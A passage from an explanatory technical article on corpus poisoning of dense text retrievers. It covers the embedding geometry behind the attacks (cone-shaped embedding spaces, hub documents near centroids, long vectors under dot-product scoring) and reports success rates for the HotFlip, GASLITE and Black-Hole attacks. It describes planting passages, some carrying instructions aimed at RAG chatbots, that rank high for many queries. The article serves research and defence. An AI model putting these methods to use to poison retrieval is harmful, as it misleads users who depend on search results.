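# Embedding geometry and adversarial ranking manipulation in text retrieval

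## How embedding search works and how it is manipulated

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning. A neural network, called the embedding model or retriever, turns each document and query into a vector (a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers). The system then returns the documents whose vectors score highest against the query's vector. Search engines use this method, and so do many chatbots that look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

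Many of these systems search text written by strangers, such as Wikipedia articles or Reddit posts. In corpus poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding a few documents to the collection, without changing the model. These documents are called adversarial passages, and an optimisation procedure has tuned their text to rank high for queries the attacker chose, even though they do not answer those queries.

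### From text to a ranking

Older search systems match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, scores a document by the query terms it contains, so it has trouble when a relevant passage uses different words from the question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage says "villain". Their retriever, DPR, uses two copies of the language model BERT, one for questions and one for passages, and each produces vectors of 768 numbers. The researchers computed vectors for 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance and stored them in an index. When a question arrives, the system computes its vector and finds the passage vectors nearest to it.

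Storing vectors in advance works only if a document's score depends only on its own vector and the query's. Scoring documents this way makes search fast, but it also lets an attacker tune a document against the model without knowing what else is in the collection.

There are two common ways to score a pair of vectors. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically,

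$$q \cdot d = \|q\| \, \|d\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\|q\|$ and $\|d\|$ are the norms (lengths) of the query and document vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity keeps only $\cos\theta$. The two agree when every vector has length 1, and otherwise they can disagree badly.

A query vector at (0.8, 0.6) and document A at (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and point in similar directions. Document B, at (0, 5), has length 5 and is 53 degrees from the query. Cosine similarity ranks A first, 0.96 to 0.6, but the dot product ranks B first, 3.0 to 0.96. If the query moves to (0.96, 0.28), its angle to B grows to 74 degrees, yet B still ranks first on the dot product, 1.4 to 0.8. A document of length 1 can't score above 1 against a query of length 1, so B outranks all such documents for every length-1 query within about 78 degrees of it. Under dot-product scoring, a document can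 therefore rank high for many unrelated queries just by having a long vector, provided someone can find a text that produces one. Cosine similarity prevents this because it depends only on direction.

The model learns where to put its vectors through contrastive training. Each training example consists of a query, a document that answers it and several that do not, and training pulls the query towards the relevant document and pushes it away from the others. Karpukhin and colleagues minimise

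$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}},$$

where $s^+$ is the query's score with the relevant document and the $s_j^-$ are its scores with the irrelevant ones. The loss approaches zero as the relevant document's score pulls clear of the rest. Irrelevant documents come cheaply: in a batch of 128 questions, the right passages for the other 127 serve as wrong answers to this one, and DPR's training adds a BM25 result that matches the question's words without containing the answer. All of these are real passages. Nothing in the loss directly governs where the network puts a string of words that nobody would write, and strings of that sort are what an attacker searches through.

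### What the attacker knows and can do

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds text to the collection being searched. The model never trains on this text, unlike in the better-known poisoning of training data. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) assume that the attacker can insert text into the collection but cannot read the rest of it, change the model or choose what users type. The attacker also wants the inserted text to carry a message, so each adversarial passage in their attack, GASLITE, opens with a fixed statement, such as a slur on a public figure or a product promotion, and continues with a string tuned to raise the whole passage's ranking. If a chatbot reads the retrieved passages, the message can be an instruction to its language model.

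How hard it is to manipulate a ranking depends on which queries the attacker targets. An attacker who knows the exact query needs a passage whose vector is close to that query's vector. In a second case, which Ben-Tov and Sharif consider more typical of real search manipulation, the attacker targets a concept, such as Harry Potter. The attacker has a sample of questions about the concept and needs the passage to appear in the results for other people's questions about it. An attacker who targets every query has to cover a far wider spread of vectors with the same few documents.

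Knowledge of the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the embedding model's weights. Most of the research assumes this, partly to measure the worst case and partly because it is often true. Popular retrievers are free to download, and one small model, MiniLM, had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif.

The usual white-box tool is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) built to fool text classifiers. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement of a single token (a character, word or word fragment) would move the model's output most in the attacker's favour. Against a retriever, the attacker repeats such replacements to raise a passage's similarity to the target queries, and the result usually reads as gibberish.

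An attacker who lacks a model's weights can tune passages on another model and hope they also work on the target. Such transferred attacks have mostly failed. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested every pairing of eight retrievers on three datasets, and every transferred attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of queries. They caution that models with secret weights may still be vulnerable, because an attacker could train a faithful imitation of the target and attack that first. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) instead presents DIGA, a black-box corpus poisoning attack, designed for attackers with no access to the model's internals.

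### The first corpus poisoning attack on dense retrievers

Earlier attacks on text search edited a passage to change its rank for one query or a handful. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) set a harder goal in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, which gave the attack its name. They wanted a small set of new passages to be retrieved for a broad range of queries the attacker has never seen. They grouped training queries by similarity, used a HotFlip-style search to tune one 50-token passage for each group, added the passages to the collection and tested on held-out queries.

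Their two main test datasets are used throughout this literature. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google queries with answers in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO pairs real search queries with 8.8 million web passages. The table gives the percentage of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage reached the top 20.

| Test bed and passages added | Contriever | Contriever-ms | DPR-nq | DPR-mul | ANCE |
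|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, 1 passage | 84.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| NQ, 10 passages | 98.1 | 52.5 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| NQ, 50 passages | 99.4 | 80.9 | 18.8 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| MS MARCO, 1 passage | 75.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MS MARCO, 10 passages | 92.2 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 98.6 | 34.9 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 11.6 |

Contriever learned from raw text, without human-labelled question-answer pairs, and a single adversarial passage among millions was enough to reach the top 20 for most queries. The attack was less effective against models that had learned from labelled pairs, which were Contriever-ms (Contriever after further training on MS MARCO), ANCE, and two versions of DPR (one trained on NQ, the other on several datasets). But with 500 passages on NQ, still under 0.02% of the collection, it succeeded on at least half the queries for every model.

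The passages also worked on unrelated subjects. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages tuned on NQ queries against Contriever into other collections. With the same model, the passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the forum Quora. Transfer between models again failed, with success below 0.5% even from Contriever to Contriever-ms.

A comparison with BM25 suggests that the weakness comes from using vectors. When Zhong and colleagues tuned passages against BM25, they got text like "what" repeated 50 times, and the attack failed on every query. Those passages targeted whole groups of queries, so the result doesn't show that BM25's word matching resists a passage that copies one particular query. The attack by Zhong and colleagues also depends on a generous assumption, made explicit in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in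 Dense Retrieval* (2025), that the attacker has a complete training set of queries, about 133,000 for NQ.

### Reading a success rate

The percentages in the table are attack success rates at 20. The attack success rate at *k* is the share of test queries with at least one adversarial passage in the top *k* results. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this appeared@k and usually set *k* to 10, the length of a typical first page of search results. It measures only ranking, not whether the passages change a chatbot's answer. One of their tests asked a RAG chatbot 20 questions about Harry Potter. Adversarial passages reached the language model for 65% of the questions but turned the answer against Harry for only 35%.

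A defence against manipulation is of little use if it ruins ordinary search, so search quality is measured separately, usually with nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the first ten results adds credit for its relevance, divided by $\log_2(i+1)$, where $i$ is its rank. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1 (or 100 in the many papers that multiply by a hundred). If a query has a single relevant document, the score is 1 when that document is at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3, and 0 below rank 10. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) chose nDCG@10 for *BEIR*, their benchmark of 18 datasets, because it handles both graded and yes-or-no judgements of relevance. But nDCG@10 is nearly useless for detecting an attack, because an adversarial passage at rank 2 leaves the score at 1 if the only relevant document is at rank 1.

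A success rate is hard to interpret on its own, most obviously because it depends on the number of injected passages. DPR-nq looks immune with one passage, slightly vulnerable with ten and highly vulnerable with 500.

The size of the collection matters too, since a larger one holds more genuine documents that might outrank the planted ones. Fifty passages make up about 0.002% of the NQ collection and 0.6% of ArguAna, a set of 8,674 arguments. But when Zhong and colleagues reused their NQ passages on other collections, the success rate was 69.6% on ArguAna and 100% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. This is probably because HotpotQA's queries are questions about Wikipedia, as NQ's are, while ArguAna's are whole arguments averaging 193 words, unlike the short questions used to create the planted passages. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same queries as well as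 the same collection.

The success rate also depends on the strength of the attack, which is easy to overlook because it is not a property of the model. Li and colleagues attacked Contriever-ms (which they call Contriever) with an improved version of HotFlip, using the same two datasets, 50 passages and 50-token length as Zhong and colleagues used in 2023. Their success rate was 89.3% on MS MARCO, where Zhong and colleagues had reported 34.9%, and 94.8% on NQ, up from 80.9%.

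Ben-Tov and Sharif found an even wider gap on an easier task, in which the attacker aims one passage at one known query. On a model called E5, the 2023 method reached the top ten for 35% of queries, and GASLITE did so for all of them. Part of the difference arose because the older method optimises tokens, the units a model reads, but an attacker has to post text, and converting the tokens to text and back often produces different tokens. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or only that the attack is weak, and telling these apart requires at least comparing models under the same attack.

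Li and colleagues tested their white-box attack on Contriever-ms and GTE, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50 passages per dataset. The attack succeeded against Contriever-ms on 89 to 99% of queries, depending on the dataset, but against GTE it succeeded on 0.0% in all three datasets and with all five random seeds. GTE also had better search results on NQ, with an nDCG@10 of 66.8 compared with 49.8 for Contriever-ms.

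Dot-product scoring accounts for some of the difference, because Contriever-ms uses it and GTE uses cosine similarity. It cannot account for all of it, because BGE-M3 also uses cosine similarity and the same attack succeeded against it on 55% of HotpotQA queries. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so one possible explanation for the difference between BGE-M3 and GTE is the directions of their vectors, in particular anisotropy (their concentration in a narrow cone) and hubness (the tendency of a few vectors to be near neighbours of very many others). Li and colleagues could not establish what protects GTE, whose developers have not published the details of its training.

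## Theory: why one document can be close to many queries

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an attacker targeting a cosine retriever can only exploit the direction of a document's embedding. How many queries one direction can be close to depends on how the model spreads its embeddings. Researchers measure that spread in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same embedding space.

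### The narrow cone

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. For vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$r = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j).$$

Li and colleagues estimated $r$ from 100,000 random pairs of documents per collection in their comparison of eight retrievers, including GTE. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, $r$ would be close to zero, and so would nearly every individual cosine. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 for the 768 dimensions that many retrievers use.

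An embedding space is strongly anisotropic if unrelated texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.7. Its vectors lie about 33 degrees from a shared axis. In 768 dimensions, a cone of that width contains a tiny fraction of all possible directions, because almost every direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given axis. A lower average cosine means the vectors are spread more evenly across directions.

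Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found such cones in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences was well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which does not yet use a word's context. In GPT-2 it stayed near 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. These vectors represent single words and come from models not trained for search. Many retrievers start from a model like BERT, but contrastive training then rearranges the space, so a retriever's cone has to be measured separately.

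Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that average cosine does not measure isotropy at all. In the statistical definition, a cloud of points is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction around its own mean, wherever that mean happens to be. Their score, IsoScore, rotates the cloud onto its principal axes (the directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated), takes the variance $\lambda_i$ along each axis and compares the list of variances with a perfectly even one. The published formula has several steps, but the algebra reduces to

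$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{d_{\text{eff}} - 1}{d - 1}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension, roughly the number of dimensions that carry the variance. The score is 0 for a line, 1 for a ball, and 0.5 for a cloud spread evenly over five of nine dimensions.

The two measures can give opposite results. As a ball-shaped cloud moves away from the origin, its average cosine approaches 1 while its IsoScore stays at 1. Conversely, a two-dimensional cloud centred on the origin, with 75 times as much variance along one axis as along the other, has an average cosine of about 0 and an IsoScore of about 0.03. Li and colleagues therefore treat the two measures as capturing separate properties, angular uniformity and variance uniformity.

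Rudman and colleagues are right about the statistical definition of isotropy, but average cosine is probably more useful than IsoScore for this problem. Under cosine scoring, an attacker can target the mean, which IsoScore removes.

### Hubs

Hubness concerns neighbours rather than angles. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define $N_k(x)$, the k-occurrence count, as the number of points in a dataset that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so $N_k$ always averages $k$. What varies is how unequally the points share those places, and the researchers measure this with the skewness

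$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points, the hubs, appear in very many neighbour lists.

For 10,000 random points in a cube, with Euclidean (straight-line) distance and $k = 5$, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. For points drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions. The hubs were the points nearest the mean. In the cube, the rank correlation between a point's $N_5$ and its distance from the mean went from −0.02 in 3 dimensions to −0.87 in 100.

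One document can be close to many queries because high-dimensional points lie in a thin shell around their mean. For standard normal data, the average distance to the mean grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7 however large $d$ is. Some points are therefore always a little closer to the mean than the rest, which also makes them closer, on average, to all other points. Radovanović and colleagues proved for normal data that, once the dimension is high enough, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added. Even a small advantage puts a point on many nearest-neighbour lists, because it applies across all the other points at once.

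Real data show a similar but weaker effect. Across 50 datasets, the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy. In most of these datasets, the hubs were more strongly associated with cluster centres than with the overall mean.

The one exception in their random-data experiments was cosine similarity on normally distributed data centred on the origin, which produced no hubs. All directions from the origin are equally likely in such data, so no vector is more central than another. The points in the cube, whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, lean towards a common direction, and they did produce hubs under cosine similarity. Hubs under cosine scoring therefore need an uneven spread of directions, such as a cone.

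These counts describe points that were already in the data. For an attack, we can instead let $N_k(x)$ be the number of test queries with document $x$ in their top $k$. If the attacker plants a single document, the attack success rate at $k$ is its $N_k$ divided by the total number of test queries. Corpus poisoning is an attempt to create a hub, as Ben-Tov and Sharif point out about their own attack.

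### The best direction is the centroid

Suppose an attacker wants one document to score well with $n$ queries, $q_1, \dots, q_n$, all of length 1, whose average pairwise cosine is $r$. Let $m$ be their centroid. A document with unit vector $u$ has an average cosine with the queries of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u \cdot q_i = u \cdot m.$$

This is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $m$, and it then equals the length of $m$. Squaring that length gives $n$ terms equal to 1 and $n(n-1)$ terms that average $r$:

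$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \|q_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} q_i \cdot q_j\Big) = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{n}.$$

So the best possible average cosine is $\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}$. For a large set of queries this is close to $\sqrt{r}$, which is greater than $r$ whenever $r$ is between 0 and 1, so a document at the centroid is closer to the queries, on average, than they are to one another. At $r = 0.06$, $\sqrt{r}$ is 0.24, and at $r = 0.74$ it is 0.86.

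The term $(1-r)/n$ raises the planted document's average cosine with the sample queries, but not with new ones. A new query from the same source has an average cosine of about $r$ with the sample queries, so its expected cosine with the planted document is $r/\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}$. With ten sample queries and $r = 0.06$, the planted document averages 0.39 on the sample and 0.15 on new queries, where the ceiling is 0.24. With ten sample queries and $r = 0.74$, it averages 0.88 on the sample and 0.85 on new queries, where the ceiling is 0.86. An attacker therefore needs only a handful of queries to get close to the ceiling when the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, but a hundred or more when they are spread almost uniformly.

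Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker wants the planted document to outscore the document now in $k$-th place for as many queries as possible. Without access to the collection, the attacker doesn't know the $k$-th documents' scores, so Ben-Tov and Sharif maximise the planted document's average similarity to the queries instead, which leads to the centroid.

Maximising average similarity can fail to maximise the share of queries reached. Suppose the queries form two tight, equal groups at right angles to each other. The centroid's direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with both groups. If the tenth-best genuine document scores 0.8 for every query, a document planted in that direction reaches the top ten for none of them, while one planted in the middle of either group reaches it for half. However, in Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-passage tests, average similarity and the share of queries reached rose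 together as the optimisation ran.

Choosing the best set of vectors for several planted documents is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore group the queries with k-means clustering, as Zhong and colleagues did, and aim one document at each group's centroid. This helps because grouped queries are more alike than queries overall, so $r$ is higher within each group, which raises the best achievable cosine.

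### The centre is closer than a neighbour

Some vector databases rank by Euclidean distance, and there the centroid has an advantage even without a cone. Take two points $x$ and $y$, drawn independently from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and total variance $V$ (the sum of the variances over all coordinates). Then

$$E\|x - \mu\|^2 = V, \qquad E\|x - y\|^2 = E\|x - \mu\|^2 + E\|y - \mu\|^2 = 2V.$$

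The cross term vanishes because the points are independent, so the expected squared distance from a point to the centre is half that between two points. A point is therefore typically closer to the centre than to another point by a factor of about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

That comparison is with a typical stored document, but a planted document has to compete with the nearest ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, worked out when the centroid wins even so. They assume that the $n$ stored vectors come from a single normal distribution. Let $V$ again be the total variance, $P$ the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest of those variances. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the centroid is closer to a given point than every other stored vector is, provided that

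$$2V - 4\sqrt{bP} > \frac{n-1}{n}\left(V + 2a\lambda_{\max} + 2\sqrt{aP}\right),$$

where $a = \log(2/\delta)$ and $b = \log(2(n-1)/\delta)$.

The left side is a lower bound on the squared distance from the point to its nearest neighbour, and the right side is an upper bound on its squared distance to the centroid. The 2 at the front is from the calculation above, and the other terms allow for chance. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close neighbour, but the lower bound falls slowly because it depends on $n$ only through a logarithm. The condition roughly requires an effective dimension above $\log(n/\delta)$ and no single direction that dominates the variance. Using variances estimated from real 768-dimensional embeddings and a collection size of one million, Li, Zhou and colleagues got 1.83 on the left and 1.70 on the right.

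The weak point is the assumption that documents form one normal cloud, since real collections consist of topics. Let $W$ be the variance within topics and $B$ the variance between them. A document's expected squared distance is $W + B$ to the overall centroid and $2W$ to another document on the same topic, so the centroid is the farther of the two when $B$ exceeds $W$. The expected squared distance to the centre of the document's own topic is $W$, still half that to another document on the topic. This agrees with the finding by Radovanović and colleagues that hubs lie near cluster centres, which in real collections are almost empty of documents.

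Cosine scoring weakens the advantage in another way. The centroid of unit vectors lies inside the sphere, but only its direction counts, which in effect pushes it out to the surface. For unit vectors the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. A document in the centroid's direction is therefore at a squared distance of about $2 - 2\sqrt{r}$ from a typical query, while an unrelated text is at about $2 - 2r$. The second divided by the first is $1 + \sqrt{r}$, so the factor of 1.41 becomes

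$$\sqrt{1 + \sqrt{r}}.$$

This is 1.36 at $r = 0.74$, 1.12 at $r = 0.06$ and exactly 1 at $r = 0$. Without a cone, the centroid of all queries has no advantage under cosine scoring, which is why Radovanović and colleagues saw no hubs in their centred normal data.

### A long enough vector beats everything

Under dot-product scoring, the earlier example of a document of length 5 generalises to any fixed collection. Let $D$ be the length of the collection's longest vector. No document in it can score more than $\|q\| D$ against a query $q$. A planted vector of length $t$ at a positive cosine $c$ to the query scores $\|q\|\, t c$, so it outranks the entire collection once

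$$t > \frac{D}{c}.$$

At $r = 0.06$, a document in the centroid's direction has an average cosine of 0.24 with the queries, so it can outrank every genuine document on a typical query if its vector is about four times as long as the longest genuine one. In practice a shorter vector is enough, because genuine documents don't align perfectly with the query. If the highest cosine between a genuine document and the query is 0.7, a factor of three is enough.

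A long document vector can rank first for many queries even if the queries don't lie in a cone. If they are spread evenly in all directions, any vector has a positive cosine with half of them, and a long enough one has the highest dot product with almost all of that half. But those cosines are typically around 0.04, so the vector would have to be about 20 or 30 times as long as ordinary ones. If the queries do lie in a cone, a far shorter vector inside it is enough, and most queries have a positive cosine with it.

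The network determines whether any text can produce such a vector. ANCE, for example, ends with layer normalisation, which rescales every vector and so limits its length. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that their attack exploited vector length against dot-product models and succeeded more where it achieved longer vectors. They leave open why Contriever allows very long vectors while mMPNet, another dot-product model, does not.

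### An idealised example

To see how much a cone helps against a cosine retriever, it is useful to have a space simple enough to solve exactly. This one is an illustration and does not describe any real model. Every text, whether query or document, has the vector

$$x = \sqrt{r}\, g + \sqrt{1-r}\, e,$$

where $g$ is a unit vector shared by all texts and $e$ is the text's own residual, a unit vector at right angles to $g$ that carries whatever is specific to the text. Two texts with unrelated residuals have a cosine of $r$, so $r$ is again the average pairwise cosine.

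The attacker plants a document exactly on $g$. It scores $\sqrt{r}$ with every query. A genuine document whose residual has cosine $s$ with the query's residual scores $r + (1-r)s$. The planted document therefore wins when

$$s < \frac{\sqrt{r} - r}{1 - r} = \frac{\sqrt{r}}{1 + \sqrt{r}}.$$

To reach the top ten, a document planted on the shared direction has to beat the tenth-best genuine document, so $s$ here is the residual cosine of that genuine document. The threshold is 0.20 at $r = 0.06$, a nearly uniform space, and 0.46 at $r = 0.74$, a narrow cone. It approaches 0.5 as $r$ approaches 1 but stays below it. The planted document therefore can't reach the top ten for a query with ten genuine documents whose residual cosines are 0.5 or more, however narrow the cone.

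If the residuals of unrelated texts were random directions in 768 dimensions, the best of 8.8 million unrelated passages (the size of MS MARCO) would reach an $s$ of about 0.19. The planted document would narrowly outrank that passage at $r = 0.06$ and easily outrank it at $r = 0.74$. The documents that can outrank the planted one are mostly those about the query's subject.

Now let the attacker target a single concept, such as Harry Potter. Queries about one concept have something in common beyond $g$, so suppose their residuals have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. Their average pairwise cosine is then $r + 0.3(1-r)$, and by the centroid result the planted document can reach an average cosine of

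$$\sqrt{r + 0.3(1-r)}$$

with a large set of them. Genuine documents score as before.

| Queries targeted | Average cosine of all texts, $r$ | Planted document's cosine | Wins if $s$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| One concept | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| One concept | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Going from the nearly uniform space to the cone more than doubles the threshold for an attack on all queries but adds only 0.07 for an attack on one concept. In general, if the targeted queries' residuals have mutual cosine $c$, the threshold rises from $\sqrt{c}$ with no cone to $(1+c)/2$ as the cone becomes infinitely narrow. It rises from 0 to 0.5 when $c = 0$, but only from 0.55 to 0.65 when $c = 0.3$, because the queries' shared subject already gives the attacker a direction to aim at.

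The cone therefore matters most when an attack targets all queries at once with few documents. An attacker who can plant a hundred documents divides the queries into a hundred groups, and each group is then more like a set of queries about a single concept.

### What the theory omits

The threshold alone does not determine the attack's success rate. The small shift in the concept attack would change the outcome only for queries whose tenth-best document has an $s$ between 0.56 and 0.63, and the number of such queries depends on how many genuine documents lie close to each query. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) models this crowding for ordinary search. It treats documents as randomly scattered with local density $\lambda$, so the chance that none lies closer to the query than the target document is $e^{-\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the volume of the ball around the query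 that reaches out to the target. If the target is a planted document, the formula implies that its chance of ranking first at a given distance falls exponentially with local density, which makes subjects with many documents harder to capture than obscure ones.

The example also assumes that queries and documents share one direction. A model could instead place its queries around one axis and its documents around another, and then the average cosine among documents would be of little use to an attacker deciding where to place an adversarial document.

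High similarity among all texts does not by itself change a ranking. In the example, a genuine document scores $r + (1-r)s$, so for any fixed $r$ below 1 the order of the genuine documents depends only on $s$. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained a small retriever with a penalty on high cosines, the average cosine on FiQA, a set of financial questions, fell from 0.801 to 0.139, but nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5. Ethayarajh notes that a cosine of 0.95 is high if random pairs average 0, but low if they average 0.99.

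The same holds for an unoptimised document. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted toxic statements without any tuned text and measured their similarity to 50 unrelated queries. The average cosine was 0.69 with the retriever E5 and 0.02 with MiniLM, but the statements never reached the top ten with either model. E5 gives every text a high score, including all the competing documents. A cone therefore improves a document's rank only if the document is closer to the cone's axis than ordinary text is.

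Finally, all three results concern vectors, but an attacker has to post text. No theorem guarantees that any text has a vector at or near the centroid. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised passages to match a single known query, the average cosine similarity was between 0.95 and 0.98 on four cosine retrievers and 0.83 on a fifth, Arctic (a perfect match would be 1). Those targets were vectors of real queries, in regions that ordinary text already occupies. The centroid of thousands of unrelated queries may lie outside such regions and be harder to reach.

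## Experiments that place vectors directly in the space

Some researchers avoid searching for text that embeds near a centroid by inserting vectors directly into a database or by using images, whose pixels they can adjust in tiny steps. These experiments measure how much ranking manipulation the arrangement of the vectors permits, whether or not any text can achieve it.

### The empty centre

Li, Zhou and colleagues based the Black-Hole Attack on their theorem about the centroid. The attacker inserts vectors near the centre of a collection and attaches harmful text to them, such as a link to a phishing site. The embedding model never processes that text, so the text and the vector need not be related.

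The name comes from a gap around the centroid of the document embeddings. The researchers embedded documents from HotpotQA with Contriever and found almost none near the centroid, by either Euclidean or cosine distance. They then split the documents into 100 clusters with k-means and found the same gap around the clusters' centres.

High-dimensional points collect in a thin shell, leaving a gap inside it where an inserted vector has almost no competition. But the model maps hardly any real documents to the centre, so anyone who wants to reach it with text has to write something unlike nearly all of them.

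The researchers also measured the share of documents that were closer to the centroid than to any other document, using HotpotQA and three BGE models with different vector sizes. Under Euclidean distance, the share was as high as 99% in small collections but only 39 to 66% at 100,000 documents. Their theorem guarantees at least 90%, even at a million documents, for normally distributed vectors with realistic variances. Real embeddings probably fall short because they group by topic instead of forming a single cloud. With clusters of about 100 documents each, the share stayed above 84% at every collection size, or above 74% under cosine distance. Queries gave almost the same figures as documents, so the attacker doesn't need to see any queries.

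### One centre or a hundred

The main experiments used 100,000 vectors each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with cosine scoring. The embedding models were Contriever, BGE-base and GTE-base (not the 7-billion-parameter GTE discussed earlier). The attacker added 1,000 vectors, or 1% of the collection. When all of them were placed around the global centroid, they filled about 30% of the top-ten places. The share rose to about 80% when Li, Zhou and colleagues spread the vectors over the centres of 100 clusters in proportion to cluster size.

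The table gives the results for cluster centres when the database compares each query with every stored vector. "Places" is the percentage of top-ten places that inserted vectors filled, and "queries" is the percentage of queries with at least one inserted vector in the top ten.

| Model | HotpotQA, places | HotpotQA, queries | MS MARCO, places | MS MARCO, queries | NQ, places | NQ, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
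| Contriever | 93.66 | 99.85 | 80.50 | 94.85 | 83.15 | 94.00 |
| BGE-base | 94.72 | 99.45 | 71.41 | 87.70 | 81.15 | 92.25 |
| GTE-base | 72.52 | 87.20 | 57.93 | 77.05 | 64.54 | 80.20 |

The paper's headline figure of 99.85% is therefore a share of queries, and the corresponding share of places is 93.66%.

Large databases usually save time by comparing the query with only some of the stored vectors. The researchers tested the attack on three such indexes: HNSW, which follows links through a graph; IVF-Flat, which searches only nearby clusters; and IVF-PQ, which also compresses the vectors. The success rates hardly changed for Contriever and BGE-base. For GTE-base on MS MARCO, HNSW cut the success rate from 77% to 53%, but that index found only 23% of the true top ten even before the attack.

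Under Euclidean distance, the attack on Contriever reached at least 99.6% of queries on every dataset. This fits the calculation that cosine scoring weakens the centroid's advantage. The experiments don't cover dot-product scoring, under which an attacker who can insert vectors could simply insert very long ones.

No text affects these rankings, so the differences between models can only come from where they put queries and documents. GTE-base was the hardest to attack on every dataset. A single adversarial passage defeated Contriever in the text attack by Zhong and colleagues, but here Contriever was only slightly easier to attack than BGE-base. This suggests that Contriever's weakness to text attacks comes largely from dot-product scoring and less from the directions of its vectors.

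The inserted vectors also made answers worse in LongRAG, a system that retrieves documents for a language model. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA and from 20.9 to 3.2 on MuSiQue, another question-answering dataset. Li, Zhou and colleagues think the model could still answer some HotpotQA questions from its own knowledge.

### How large a 1% budget is

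Text attacks insert a far smaller share of the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 10 passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO (about 0.0001%) when they targeted a concept, and up to 100 (about 0.001%) when they targeted all queries. A 1% rate would mean inserting 88,000 passages, roughly 9,000 and 900 times as many. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the higher rate and describe it as the trade-off for not using any queries.

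Much of that budget probably goes to duplicates. A thousand vectors spread over 100 clusters average ten per cluster, just enough to fill a top ten. On HotpotQA with Contriever, the inserted vectors filled 47.5% of the top-ten places at a 0.5% budget and 93.7% at 1%, with no further gain at 1.5%. At 0.1%, or about one vector per cluster, they still filled 19 to 31% of the places, depending on the dataset. That is an average of two or three of the ten results per query, so an attacker who needs only one result in the top ten could succeed with much less than 1%.

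However, the test collections were also small, which makes an attack easier. The full MS MARCO collection is 88 times as large as the sample tested. The centroid reliably outranked its neighbours in clusters of about 100 documents. To keep clusters that small as the collection grows, an attacker needs one vector for every 100 documents, which is again 1% of the collection.

### Who can insert a vector

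Someone who edits Wikipedia or posts on Reddit cannot directly control the vector, because the search system's operator computes it from the text.

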